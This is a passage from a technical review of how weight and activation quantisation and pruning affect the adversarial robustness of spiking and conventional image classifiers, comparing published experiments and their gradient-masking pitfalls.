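Rounding moves each weight by at most half a step, so it moves the sum by at most (Δ/2)·Σⱼ|xⱼ|. For these inputs, that bound is 0.007 at 8 bits, 0.136 at 4 bits and 0.95 at 2 bits. The three full-precision gaps are 0.009, 0.031 and 0.091, so 8-bit rounding could not have changed the output in any of the three cases. The 4-bit bound is larger than all three gaps, so it does not rule out a change in any of the cases. *HyperSNN* (2023) similarly states that a weight-quantised model keeps its output under small input noise if the weighted sum stays clear of zero and the quantisation step is small enough.

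Real neurons have far more than three inputs, and their rounding errors partly cancel. If 100 inputs equal 1 and the errors are independent and evenly spread, the worst-case total error is 50 steps, but the typical total is about 2.9 steps. For weights scaled to a maximum of 1, this typical error is 0.023 at 8 bits and 0.41 at 4 bits. The 4-bit error would be about 41% of the way from zero to a firing threshold of 1.

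### Neurons close to their thresholds

In the example, the neuron closest to its threshold was the easiest to attack. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, give two theoretical arguments that neurons close to their threshold are the main limit on the robustness of SNNs trained directly with surrogate gradients.

For a small perturbation of size ε, the squared change in the network's output is at most about ε²·‖J‖², where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. Surrogate gradients peak at the threshold, so having more neurons near it makes J larger and raises the limit on how much an attack can change the output. The bound assumes a continuously differentiable network, so it applies to the smoothed network that the attacker uses to calculate gradients, not to the SNN itself.

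The second argument concerns flipped spikes. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to a membrane potential V, the probability that the neuron's output flips is

P = Φ(−|V − θ|/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.05, a neuron 0.009 from its threshold flips 43 per cent of the time and one 0.091 away flips 3 per cent of the time. The formula is correct, but it is about random noise on the potential, whereas an attacker chooses the direction of the change. A further theorem tries to close this distance by treating the network as a linear map for as long as no spike changes, and taking the most sensitive of the maps within reach of the attacker. This would work for a continuous function. The output of an SNN jumps when a spike flips, and the bound leaves out the jumps, which are where an attacker's success comes from. The theory therefore makes a plausible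 case for the importance of near-threshold neurons without proving it.

Threshold Guarding Optimization (TGO) is a defence with two parts. The first is a training penalty of max(0, δ − |V − θ|) on every neuron whose membrane potential V comes within a margin δ of the threshold θ. The penalty's weight starts near zero and grows, because a large penalty at the start prevented good convergence. The second part adds Gaussian noise to the membrane potentials, which makes firing probabilistic, so a small shift in potential changes the probability of firing only slightly. TGO reduced the number of near-threshold neurons by about 40 per cent.

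The main test ran a wide residual network, WRN-16, on CIFAR-10 with four time steps. All attacks had ε = 8/255, with a step size of 0.01 for PGD. Adversarial training used two-step PGD with ε of only 2/255, and the regularised version also penalised weights that let the output change quickly with the input.

| Training | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 40 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
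| Ordinary | 93.32% | 14.05% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary with TGO | 88.79% | 51.40% | 6.14% | 0.45% |
| Adversarial | 91.32% | 39.14% | 17.45% | 12.93% |
| Adversarial with TGO | 88.16% | 63.03% | 35.01% | 20.11% |
| Regularised adversarial | 91.44% | 42.02% | 19.81% | 14.18% |
| Regularised adversarial with TGO | 87.33% | 69.16% | 47.69% | 33.13% |

With regularised adversarial training, TGO raised retained robustness under 40-step PGD from 0.16 to 0.38 but lowered clean accuracy by about four points. With ordinary training, the strong result against FGSM almost disappeared under 40-step PGD. In the best network, accuracy fell from 38.07 per cent at 20 steps to 33.13 per cent at 40, so a longer attack would probably have lowered it further.

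An experiment that tested the two parts of TGO separately fits the theory poorly. It used CIFAR-100, a VGG-11 network and regularised adversarial training. Under 40-step PGD, the strongest attack tested, accuracy was 6.9 per cent with neither part, 6.2 with the penalty alone, 9.1 with the noise alone and 9.3 with both. Nearly all the benefit against this attack came from the noise, although only the penalty moves neurons away from the threshold.

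Noise also makes the attacker's gradients less reliable. In separate tests on CIFAR-100, Wang, Zhang and colleagues compensated by averaging the gradient over three runs. Against 7 steps of Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, TGO with adversarial training scored 18.93 per cent, while a rival method that makes gradients sparser scored 14.48 per cent. After 40 steps, the scores were 7.53 and 7.20 per cent. The penalty could also cause the kind of gradient masking that Wang, Zhao and colleagues reported, since it moves potentials away from the peak of the surrogate gradient.

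Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *MPD-SGR*, independently reached a similar conclusion about near-threshold neurons. They model the membrane potentials in a layer as a Gaussian distribution, calculate the share that falls where the surrogate gradient is above zero, and penalise that share during training. On CIFAR-10, without adversarial training, their network kept 20.55 per cent accuracy under PGD, compared with 8.55 per cent for the best earlier method they list. Their penalty also targets the attacker's gradient directly, so the same reservation applies.

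Wang, Zhang and colleagues did not test quantised or pruned weights, and they list hardware deployment among the things they left out. We infer from their result and the arithmetic above that rounding affects robustness by moving neurons towards or away from their thresholds.

In the Gaussian model, rounding can raise or lower the share of potentials near the threshold. Suppose the potentials in a layer average 0.5 below the threshold with a standard deviation of 0.2. Then 2.1 per cent of them lie within 0.1 of the threshold. Rounding errors with a standard deviation of 0.15 would widen the spread to 0.25 and raise that share to 4.7 per cent. In a layer whose potentials centre on the threshold, the same errors would lower the share from 38 to 31 per cent. The first case is probably closer to practice, because most neurons in an SNN are silent most of the time. That gives some reason to expect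 rounding without retraining to reduce robustness. But the initial distribution of potentials differs between networks, and Jiang and colleagues note that some training methods move potentials closer to the threshold to improve accuracy.

### From one neuron to a network

The calculation so far covers one time step. With direct coding the neuron receives the same pixels at every step, so an attacker's change builds up in the membrane potential. *Robust Stable Spiking Neural Networks* gives the size of the build-up. If the attack shifts the input sum by J at each step, then after t steps without a spike the potential has shifted by

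J·(1 − λᵗ)/(1 − λ)

With λ = 0.9 and four steps, this is 3.44·J. Rounding errors accumulate by the same formula. If the example neuron has a threshold of 1.5, the full-precision version fires at step 4, when it reaches 1.517. The 4-bit version reaches only 1.376 at that step and fires at step 5, so it would not fire at all in a network that runs for four time steps.

The formula no longer holds once a neuron has fired, because the clean and attacked versions may reset at different times, and the difference between their potentials then jumps. The paper leaves out the reset to keep its analysis manageable.

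Deeper layers receive spikes, so an attack or a rounding error reaches them only if it adds or removes a spike. The next neuron's sum then changes by a whole weight, perhaps 0.62, however small the original shift was. Spiking layers can therefore erase a perturbation or enlarge it abruptly. According to *Defensive Quantization* (2019), conventional networks tend to magnify perturbations more gradually from layer to layer, and the magnification tends to be larger with fewer bits.

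How much a layer can magnify a difference depends partly on the spectral norm of its weight matrix, which is the most the matrix can stretch any input. *Robust Stable Spiking Neural Networks* gives an upper limit of √(1/(1 − λ)) times this norm, for differences summed over time in the simplified model without resets. The factor that depends on the leak appears to be too small. With λ = 0.9 and a single weight of 1, a difference of one spike at each of eight time steps grows by a factor of 3.9, which is more than the limit of 3.2. Replacing the square root with 1/(1 − λ) gives a safe limit that is still proportional to the spectral norm.

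Because of that dependence, pruning can make a layer more sensitive, even though deleting a connection always makes a single neuron less sensitive. Take two neurons that share two inputs, with weights (1, 1) and (1, −0.9). Pruning the smallest weight, −0.9, changes the second pair to (1, 0) and raises the spectral norm from 1.43 to 1.62, because the two neurons now respond more similarly and a single change to the input can push both at once.

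A flipped spike also matters only if its effect reaches the output. In *MCEL*, Yayla and Kumar (2026) argue that a quantised conventional network's tolerance to bit errors in its weights depends on the output margin, the difference between the highest and second-highest class scores. Training for larger margins improved accuracy by up to 15 per cent at a bit error rate of 1 per cent. *Towards Explainable Bit Error Tolerance of Resistive RAM-Based Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) proves the corresponding result for a single neuron with binary output, which tolerates more bit errors without flipping the further its sum is from the threshold. Both results concern damaged weights rather than altered inputs, but rounding the weights and attacking the inputs reduce the same margin, so the less margin rounding leaves, the less an attacker has to overcome.

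For a whole network, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate the smallest successful perturbation with a ratio much like ε*. The numerator is the margin over a rival class, and the denominator is the sum of the absolute differences between the two classes' gradients. They take the rival with the smallest ratio, move the input, and repeat until the predicted class changes. In an SNN those gradients must come from a surrogate, whose quality limits the accuracy of the estimate.

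Interval bounds do not use gradients. *Toward Robust Spiking Neural Network Against Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) computes upper and lower bounds for every membrane potential and spike through each layer and time step. At ε = 0.01, the sum in the full-precision example neuron lies between 0.429 and 0.453. With θ = 0.45, the neuron might or might not fire, so the next layer's bounds must cover both cases. The 4-bit sum lies between 0.39 and 0.41, so that neuron cannot fire. Uncertain spikes widen the intervals in later layers, which makes the guarantee conservative, but the same calculation can compare a network before and after compression.

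### What bit width leaves open

For a given weight range and quantiser, bit width fixes the step Δ and so the largest possible rounding error. In the example, whether 4-bit rounding helped or hurt depended on whether the errors raised or lowered the neuron's sum and on which side of the threshold the neuron started, and bit width determines neither. A network contains many neurons that rounding helps and many that it hurts. If rounding mostly replaces one set of near-threshold neurons with another, individual images may become easier or harder to attack while robust accuracy over the whole test set hardly changes.

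Retraining can reverse the effect of compression on ε*. With θ = 0.45, pruning raised the example neuron's ε* from 0.008 to 0.133 by lowering its sum to 0.321. If the rest of the network depends on the old sum, further training may restore it. Raising the first weight from 0.62 to 0.77 would restore the sum and return ε* to 0.008. Shrinking the second weight from −0.35 to −0.11 would also restore the sum, but ε* would then be 0.012, 50% higher than in the original neuron. Both changes give the same sum on the clean input, so ordinary retraining would not particularly favour the second.

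Retraining for robustness might help. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks*, Song, Fallon and Li (2020) retrained conventional networks to reduce the damage from rounding and attacks together, and report that this restored accuracy under attack better than their baselines did. They also found that adversarially trained networks lose accuracy when quantised, so robustness gained before rounding may not survive it.

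## Quantised conventional networks: why studies disagree

Attacks on quantised ANNs have produced seemingly contradictory results. The review *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that quantisation without adversarial training raised robustness in some studies and lowered it in others. It cites *Defensive Quantization* as evidence that quantisation lowers robustness, while *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2024) cites the same paper as evidence that using fewer bits raises it. Both readings have some support because *Defensive Quantization* tested networks with and without a special training penalty.

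The experiments also differ in whether they round the weights, the activations or both, and in how strong the attack is. Networks trained only on clean images have very little robustness to lose, since PGD at ε = 8/255 defeats almost all of them. If two such networks score differently under a weaker attack, the difference may come from the attack.

### Error amplification

*Defensive Quantization* (Lin, Gan and Han, 2019) tested whether rounding a network's activations makes it more robust to adversarial attacks. There was good reason to expect this, because reducing the number of colours in an image removes some adversarial perturbations, and rounding activations might do the same inside the network. The test used a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, with the activations rounded but not the weights, and an FGSM attack with ε = 8/255. The right half of the table shows networks trained with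 the paper's penalty, which is explained below.

| Activation bits | Ordinary: clean | FGSM | Retained | With penalty: clean | FGSM | Retained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full precision | 94.8% | 39.3% | 0.41 | 95.9% | 49.1% | 0.51 |
| 5 | 94.7% | 30.2% | 0.32 | 95.8% | 51.8% | 0.54 |
| 4 | 93.9% | 19.0% | 0.20 | 95.8% | 49.8% | 0.52 |
| 3 | 92.8% | 14.1% | 0.15 | 95.6% | 51.3% | 0.54 |
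| 2 | 84.9% | 8.5% | 0.10 | 95.6% | 50.4% | 0.53 |
| 1 | 42.0% | 9.0% | 0.21 | 95.8% | 51.3% | 0.54 |

At 4 bits the ordinary network has lost less than one point of clean accuracy, but its retained robustness has halved. A VGG-16 network did worse, losing 25.3 points of accuracy under FGSM at 5 bits with no loss on clean images. (The ratio of 0.21 at one bit means little, because 9 per cent is about what guessing would give.)

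Lin, Gan and Han attribute the loss to error amplification. Their networks clip activations to the range from 0 to 6. With 3 bits, the eight permitted values are 6/7 (about 0.86) apart, and the rounding boundaries lie halfway between them, at 0.43, 1.29 and so on. A clean activation of 1.0 rounds to 0.86. If an attack raises it to 1.1, it still rounds to 0.86 and the perturbation disappears, but at 1.3 it rounds to 1.71, so quantisation enlarges a change of 0.3 to 0.86.

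Rounding replaces many small changes with a few large ones. If activations are spread evenly between rounding boundaries, a change d smaller than the step Δ crosses a boundary with probability d/Δ and then becomes a full step. The average change is still d, but the mean squared change is d·Δ instead of d². For d = 0.1 and Δ = 0.86, the root-mean-square change grows from 0.1 to 0.29.

The measured effect was less one-sided. Lin, Gan and Han compared clean and attacked activations A and A′ after the first convolutional layer, using the relative distance

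D = ‖A − A′‖₂ / ‖A‖₂

Rounding to 3 bits reduced this distance for small ε but increased it once ε exceeded 3/255. The reduction presumably occurs because real activations are spread unevenly, with many near zero and some way from the first rounding boundary. But perturbations grow from layer to layer, and in deeper layers they may be large enough for rounding to enlarge them further.

### The Lipschitz penalty

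If growth between layers is the problem, training can try to prevent it. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. For a linear layer this is the spectral norm of the weight matrix. The constant for a whole network is at most the product of the constants for its layers, so ten layers that each stretch by 1.5 could stretch a perturbation by a factor of 58. *Defensive Quantization* keeps each factor close to 1 by adding a penalty to the ordinary loss L:

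L + (β/2)·Σₗ ‖WₗᵀWₗ − I‖²

Here Wₗ is the weight matrix of layer l, I is the identity matrix and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when WₗᵀWₗ = I, in which case the layer preserves distances exactly.

With β = 0.001, accuracy under FGSM no longer fell as the number of bits decreased. Most of the improvement came from the penalty, which raised the full-precision network's accuracy under FGSM from 39.3 to 49.1 per cent. Rounding added at most 2.7 points. The penalty also restored the one-bit network's clean accuracy, which suggests that ordinary training had failed at one bit for reasons unrelated to attacks.

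A stronger attack removes most of the gain. In a later experiment with one-bit activations and β = 0.002, the method raised accuracy under FGSM from 39 to 53 per cent at ε = 8/255, but under PGD only from 1 to 4 per cent. Against PGD images transferred from a separate VGG-16, accuracy fell from 64 to 50 per cent. Lin, Gan and Han report no sign of gradient masking, and their white-box attacks did remain stronger than the transferred ones. But the method helped mainly against the one-step attack and made the network more vulnerable to transferred images, so it did not clearly make the network more robust. Results were better on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, where accuracy rose from 5 to 10 per cent under PGD and from 58 to 60 per cent under transferred PGD.

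The method worked better on top of adversarial training. Adding the penalty and one-bit activations to adversarial training with a randomised version of FGSM raised PGD accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 43 to 50 per cent and clean accuracy from 91.6 to 94.0 per cent. Song and colleagues later tried to reproduce *Defensive Quantization* and report weaker results than those published. They also found that the penalty required too much computation for deep, wide networks.

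### Weights and activations tested separately

*Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre, 2019) separates the effects of rounding weights and rounding activations. It compares convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN at 1 to 4 bits, with either the weights alone or both weights and activations rounded.

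The tests used five attacks: FGSM, BIM, SPSA, ZOO and Carlini–Wagner. BIM, the basic iterative method, is PGD without the random start, and ran for 100 steps. SPSA and ZOO estimate the gradient using only the network's outputs. SPSA randomly changes the whole image, while ZOO slightly raises and lowers the value of one pixel at a time and compares the outputs. FGSM, BIM and SPSA had ε = 0.03, just under 8/255. Carlini–Wagner is designed to find the smallest successful perturbation and has no fixed limit on its size. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under every attack except Carlini–Wagner.

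| Attack | Full precision | 4 bits, weights and activations | 1 bit, weights and activations | 1 bit, weights only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 89% | 88% | 79% | 88% |
| FGSM | 12% | 18% | 66% | 11% |
| BIM | 7% | 6% | 66% | 7% |
| SPSA | 0% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| ZOO | 0% | 73% | 56% | 0% |

The fully one-bit network appeared very robust against FGSM and BIM, but SPSA cut its accuracy to 16 per cent, so most of that robustness was gradient masking. A small gain may remain, since the full-precision network scored zero against SPSA. The Carlini–Wagner attack overturned nearly all the networks' correct answers, but needed changes about a third larger on the one-bit network. Bernhard and colleagues interpret these remaining differences as a sign that the one-bit network is hard to optimise against, which could again mean that the attacks make it look more robust than it is.

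Rounded activations explain the ZOO results. If moving a pixel slightly leaves every activation on the same side of its rounding boundary, the output does not change and the estimated gradient is zero. If an activation crosses a boundary, the output jumps and the estimate becomes very large. Neither estimate gives the attack a useful direction. When only the weights were rounded, the output still varied smoothly with the input, and ZOO reduced accuracy to zero at every bit width. So something very like gradient masking can weaken a gradient-free attack.

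Transfer attacks were much weaker than direct ones. BIM images made on the full-precision network reduced the accuracy of the network with 4-bit weights to 27 per cent on CIFAR-10, compared with 8 per cent for a direct attack. Bernhard and colleagues found that the loss gradients of networks with different bit widths were nearly at right angles to each other. But each network was trained separately, and two full-precision networks trained that way might also differ considerably. If a designer quantised a network after training, an attacker with the full-precision original would probably do better.

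Gorsline, Smith and Merkel (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks*, found that quantisation can raise or lower accuracy under attack, depending on the attack's strength. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons on MNIST and rounded only the weights, to between 1 and 10 bits. More bits improved accuracy under FGSM attacks weaker than about 0.01, or 2.5 brightness levels, while fewer bits improved it under stronger attacks. For a simpler task, separating two interlocking spirals, this threshold was about 0.125.

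They explain this geometrically. Higher precision lets a network draw tighter boundaries around its classes, which helps with clean images but may leave each image closer to a boundary. For weights with q bits and an input with n values, their estimate of the average distance to the nearest boundary is

1/(2^(q+1/2)·n^(3/2))

so each extra bit halves the distance. For a one-bit network on MNIST, where n = 784, this gives about 0.000016, whereas an FGSM attack at the critical strength moves the image by 0.28 in the same units. The formula assumes that the network uses all the fineness its weights allow, which trained networks evidently do not. It offers a reason for the direction of the effect but cannot predict its size.

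Gorsline and colleagues used only FGSM attacks, so the benefit of low precision they found on MNIST may partly be gradient masking. On the spirals, accuracy fell to zero and then rose again as the attack grew stronger, because FGSM's single full-size step carried points across the other spiral and back into their own class. They also cite Duncan and colleagues (2020), who found quantised networks more robust than full-precision ones and confirmed that attacks transfer less well between quantised networks.

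The MNIST result is compatible with error amplification, in which rounding helps against small perturbations and hurts against large ones, even though it appears to show the reverse. *Defensive Quantization* rounded activations, while the MNIST experiment rounded weights, which does not create new steps in the network's response to an image.

### Adversarially trained networks

Networks trained to resist PGD are a better test because they have some robustness to lose. Song and colleagues rounded the weights of such networks to 3 bits and found severe losses. The table compares these networks with ordinary ones. The paper does not give the perturbation limits, so its PGD figures can be compared only with one another.

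| Network | Full precision: clean | PGD | 3-bit weights: clean | PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.2% | 4.4% | 99.0% | 2.6% |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 98.4% | 97.8% | 42.7% | 33.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.0% | 2.2% | 47.9% | 11.1% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 87.3% | 66.8% | 19.8% | 17.9% |

On MNIST, the adversarially trained network was clearly more fragile than the ordinary one. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network also collapsed, so the rounding was probably too coarse for it. The adversarially trained network lost most of its clean accuracy on both datasets, so the classifier failed as a whole. Its retained robustness on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.77 to 0.90, but this means little at 19.8 per cent clean accuracy.

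Song and colleagues analyse the loss by writing out the change in a layer's output when rounding changes its weights by ΔW and an attack changes its input by Δx:

(W + ΔW)(x + Δx) − Wx = W·Δx + ΔW·x + ΔW·Δx

The first term on the right is the effect of the attack on the original layer, and ΔW·x is the effect of rounding on the clean input. They drop the last term as small and use the spectral norm of ΔW to measure the damage from rounding. In the last layer of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, this norm was above 2, higher than in the other networks. But only the dropped term, ΔW·Δx, shows whether rounding has changed the layer's sensitivity to the attack. A large ΔW·x mainly predicts wrong answers on clean images, and these did occur.

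Their remedy combines retraining for wider margins with a nonlinear rescaling of the weights in the last layers. On CIFAR-10 the resulting 3-bit network scored 92.2 per cent on clean images and 86.9 per cent under PGD. The retraining seems to protect clean accuracy, which was 90.1 per cent at 3 bits without the rescaling. However, the same network kept 90.7 per cent accuracy under strong white-box FGSM but only 51.7 per cent under strong FGSM transferred from another network. An attacker who knows the weights should do better than one who does not, so the high scores under PGD and white-box FGSM come from gradient masking. The paper itself introduces the rescaling as a gradient-masking method.

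Li and colleagues found no such collapse. They quantised both the weights and activations of a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and compared adversarial training before quantisation, during it, at both stages and not at all. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under PGD at ε = 8/255.

| Before quantisation | Quantisation | 32 bits | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
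| Adversarial training | After training | 77.1 / 46.4 | 77.0 / 46.6 | 77.0 / 47.7 | 76.2 / 47.8 |
| Adversarial training | With clean training | 90.9 / 0.0 | 90.5 / 0.0 | 90.3 / 0.1 | 89.0 / 0.1 |
| Adversarial training | With adversarial training | 77.5 / 46.3 | 77.4 / 47.4 | 77.6 / 47.6 | 76.2 / 48.5 |
| Random weights | With adversarial training | 76.3 / 46.8 | 74.4 / 46.8 | 74.0 / 46.5 | 72.2 / 45.8 |
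| Ordinary training | With adversarial training | 70.7 / 41.3 | 67.2 / 36.9 | 67.5 / 37.1 | 65.0 / 50.3 |

The training used during quantisation affects robustness far more than the number of bits does. Sixty epochs of training on clean data removed nearly all the robustness gained from adversarial training, even in the 32-bit network, which was not rounded. Rounding without further training preserved that robustness. Li and colleagues conclude that earlier studies disagreed because they applied adversarial training at different stages or left it out.

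Their summary says that a robust network rounded after training becomes less robust with fewer bits, but their figures show a rise from 46.4 to 47.8 per cent. Such a small difference could easily be noise. The jump to 50.3 per cent in the bottom row is larger, and it is stranger because clean accuracy falls at the same time. It would need to be checked with attacks other than PGD.

The results probably differ from those for the 3-bit networks of Song and colleagues because of the quantiser as well as the extra bit. Li and colleagues placed more of the permitted values where most of the weights lie, while Song and colleagues spaced them evenly. At 2 bits, the post-training method used by Li and colleagues failed too.

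Adversarial training during quantisation adds about seven times the computation of an ordinary pass when each attack takes seven steps. Li and colleagues also tried transferring robustness from a robust full-precision network without generating new attacks. At 4 bits, this gave 74.4 per cent clean and 45.1 per cent robust accuracy, close to the results of adversarial training.

In an appendix to *Defensive Quantization*, Lin, Gan and Han adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with full-precision activations and with two kinds of 2-bit activations. For one kind, they clipped the activations, as in their other networks. For the other, they followed an earlier defence and passed the activations through a tanh curve, which flattens at both ends, before quantising them.

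| Activations | Clean | White-box PGD | Transferred PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full precision | 83.5% | 50.5% | 65.6% |
| 2 bits, clipped | 79.0% | 48.9% | 59.4% |
| 2 bits, tanh | 81.6% | 71.0% | 61.6% |

The transferred attack is more effective than the white-box attack against the tanh network, a standard sign of gradient masking, so the network's large apparent advantage in robustness over the others is unreliable. The clipped network shows no such sign. Its retained robustness is 0.62, against 0.61 at full precision, so its robust accuracy fell roughly in line with its clean accuracy.

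### One-bit networks

The extreme case is the binarised network, whose weights and activations are all −1 or 1. Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018), in *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, were the first to report that such networks resist attacks. As Bernhard and colleagues point out, the evidence came only from MNIST and from networks that rounded at random. Random rounding makes the gradient vary between runs, and later researchers attributed the apparent robustness to this variation.

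*ARBiBench* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is a much broader comparison, testing seven ways of binarising a ResNet-18 against ten attacks. The table gives retained robustness on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.03 for some of the attacks.

| Attack | Information used | Full precision | Seven binarised networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | Gradients | 0.57 | 0.15 to 0.44 |
| PGD | Gradients | 0.08 | 0.00 to 0.05 |
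| NATTACK | Output scores | 0.07 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Square | Output scores | 0.18 | 0.17 to 0.28 |
| Boundary | Predicted class only | 0.64 | 0.68 to 0.75 |
| Evolutionary | Predicted class only | 0.38 | 0.79 to 0.82 |

The full-precision network is more robust than the binarised ones to white-box attacks, but less robust to attacks that use only the predicted class, by a wide margin for the evolutionary attack. Results are close for attacks that use output scores, with the full-precision network ahead of five of the seven binarised networks on average. This qualifies the paper's general statement that binarised networks do better under black-box attacks.

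PGD, limited to the same ε as the evolutionary attack, found an adversarial input for at least 95 per cent of the images that each binarised network classified correctly. The evolutionary attack failed to find most of these inputs in its 10,000 queries, so the large black-box gains do not mean that the binarised networks lack adversarial inputs. If each network is scored by its worst result against any attack in the table, the full-precision network scores 0.07 and the best binarised network 0.03. Binarisation would still benefit a device that reveals only its predicted class and limits the number of queries, but it would not slow an attacker who has a copy of the weights.

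On ImageNet, binarised networks were instead more robust to white-box attacks than the full-precision network. Zhao and colleagues also report better black-box results there, but these do not rule out gradient masking, because CIFAR-10 networks with good black-box results failed almost completely under PGD. White-box attacks have to use a substitute for the gradient at every binarised layer, and Zhao and colleagues cite work that traced the apparent robustness of binarised networks to vanishing gradients. The ImageNet gain may be real, but confirming it requires testing with an attack designed for these networks.

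Images made to fool one binarised network also worked well on other binarised networks and on the full-precision one, but images made to fool the full-precision network worked poorly on the binarised ones. Bernhard and colleagues also found poor transfer in that direction.

### Is there a break at 8 bits?

Many low-power chips run only 8-bit networks. *David and Goliath* (Costa and Pinto, 2024) found that these resisted some attacks far better than 32-bit networks. *Breaking TinyML* (Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues, 2026) tested the same small CIFAR-10 architecture on adversarial images made with PGD on a separate full-precision network, at ε = 8/255. The other rows in the table are Costa and Pinto's results.

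| Attack | 8 bits: clean | Attacked | 32 bits: clean | Attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transferred PGD | 85.3% | 38.0% | 84.8% | 40.2% |
| ZOO | 87.5% | 87.5% | 88.3% | 24.7% |
| Square | 87.5% | 82.3% | 88.3% | 6.1% |
| Boundary | 87.5% | 6.5% | 88.3% | 7.7% |

ZOO has no effect on the 8-bit network, and it had little effect on Bernhard and colleagues' networks with rounded activations. Transferred PGD, however, reduces the 8-bit network's accuracy slightly more than the 32-bit network's. Huckelberry and colleagues' figures fit the explanation that both networks are about equally vulnerable and that ZOO fails on the 8-bit one because of masking. This is simpler than their own conclusion that their attack exploits a weakness specific to quantised hardware. The Boundary attack results also support this simpler explanation, although the attack needed larger changes on the 8-bit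 network (0.08 compared with 0.01).

The Square Attack results are harder to explain because the attack does not estimate gradients. Perhaps rounding the outputs to 8 bits hides the small score improvements the attack relies on. If so, gradient-free attacks that use scores are a less fair way to compare networks than they appear.

The best evidence on widths below 8 bits comes from Li and colleagues, who compared networks at 8, 6, 4 and 2 bits. Between 8 and 4 bits, nearly all their adversarially trained networks kept their robust accuracy to within about a point. At 2 bits, seven of the eight combinations of preparation and training failed to converge, and the eighth had no robustness at any width. In *Defensive Quantization*, robustness to FGSM was already lower at 5 bits and fell steadily at smaller widths, but the experiment had no 8-bit network. Gorsline and colleagues quantised only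 the weights, from 1 to 10 bits, and their curves show no particular change at 8. None of these experiments shows an abrupt change just below 8 bits. The abrupt failures occur at 3 bits or fewer, usually with a sharp loss of clean accuracy as well.

Patch attacks replace only a small area of the image with a conspicuous pattern. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) trained networks against such attacks at 32, 8, 5, 4 and 2 bits, and reports that attacks on ImageNet rarely succeeded at any of these bit widths. Patches have no ε in the usual sense, so this result is weak evidence of robustness to small changes spread over the whole image.

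### What could carry over to spiking networks

Any amplification or masking caused by an SNN's binary signals is already present before its weights are quantised. The ANN experiments that quantised only the weights are therefore the closer match, and they found much smaller effects. In Bernhard and colleagues' networks, quantising the weights to 1 to 4 bits left accuracy under the BIM, SPSA and ZOO attacks almost unchanged. Under a weak PGD attack (ε = 1/255), Li and colleagues found that reducing the weights to 2 bits raised robust accuracy by 7.3 points, compared with 33.5 points for reducing the activations to 2 bits.

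One network tested by Gorsline and colleagues used a step function in its hidden neurons, so each neuron sent one of two values, much like a spiking neuron that runs for a single time step. Using fewer weight bits made this network more robust to FGSM, as it did for the networks with smooth activations. But a network that runs for only one time step cannot show what happens when rounding errors build up in the membrane potential.

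The effect of clean fine-tuning should carry over to SNNs, because it does not depend on the type of activation. Schaefer and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary gesture network on clean data while quantising it. If a designer did the same with an adversarially trained SNN, the network would probably keep its accuracy but lose its robustness, and an ordinary accuracy test would not detect the loss.

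ZOO and Square could also give misleading results on SNNs. If an SNN's output is a spike count over four time steps, each class has only five possible scores, and most small changes to the image will not alter any of them. A score-based attack could then fail even when a transferred attack, or a white-box attack with a well-chosen surrogate gradient, would succeed.

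## Pruned conventional networks: standard and robustness-aware pruning

Studies of pruned ANNs disagree about whether sparsity improves robustness. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018) conclude in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* that moderate sparsity improves it but too much reduces it. In *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019) start from earlier evidence that a network needs much more capacity to resist attacks than to classify clean images, which suggests that removing connections should reduce robustness.

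Part of the disagreement arises because the experiments start from different networks and choose the connections to delete in different ways.

| Starting network | Basis for deleting connections | What the experiment measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | Size of the weights | Whether sparsity alone creates robustness |
| Adversarial training | Size of the weights | How much robustness survives a rule that ignores attacks |
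| Adversarial training | Loss on attacked images | How much robustness a better rule can save |

Training after pruning also affects robustness. Clean retraining removed nearly all the robustness of the quantised networks that Li and colleagues tested, and it would probably do the same to pruned ones.

### How sparsity could help

Guo and colleagues begin with a linear classifier for two equally common classes. If an attacker may change every input value by up to ε, robust accuracy is at most

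(t/2) · w·(μ₊ − μ₋) / (ε·‖w‖₁)

where t is the clean accuracy, μ₊ and μ₋ are the average correctly classified inputs of the two classes, and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. As with ε* for the single neuron, pruning shrinks the denominator, so it raises the limit only if the numerator shrinks more slowly.

For deep networks, they use ReLU neurons, which pass on positive sums and replace negative ones with zero, and delete a random share α of the connections in each layer. They show that the expected Lipschitz constant is at most c·(1 − η), where c depends on the unpruned weights and η grows with α. With a smaller Lipschitz constant, an attacker must change the input more to overcome a given output margin.

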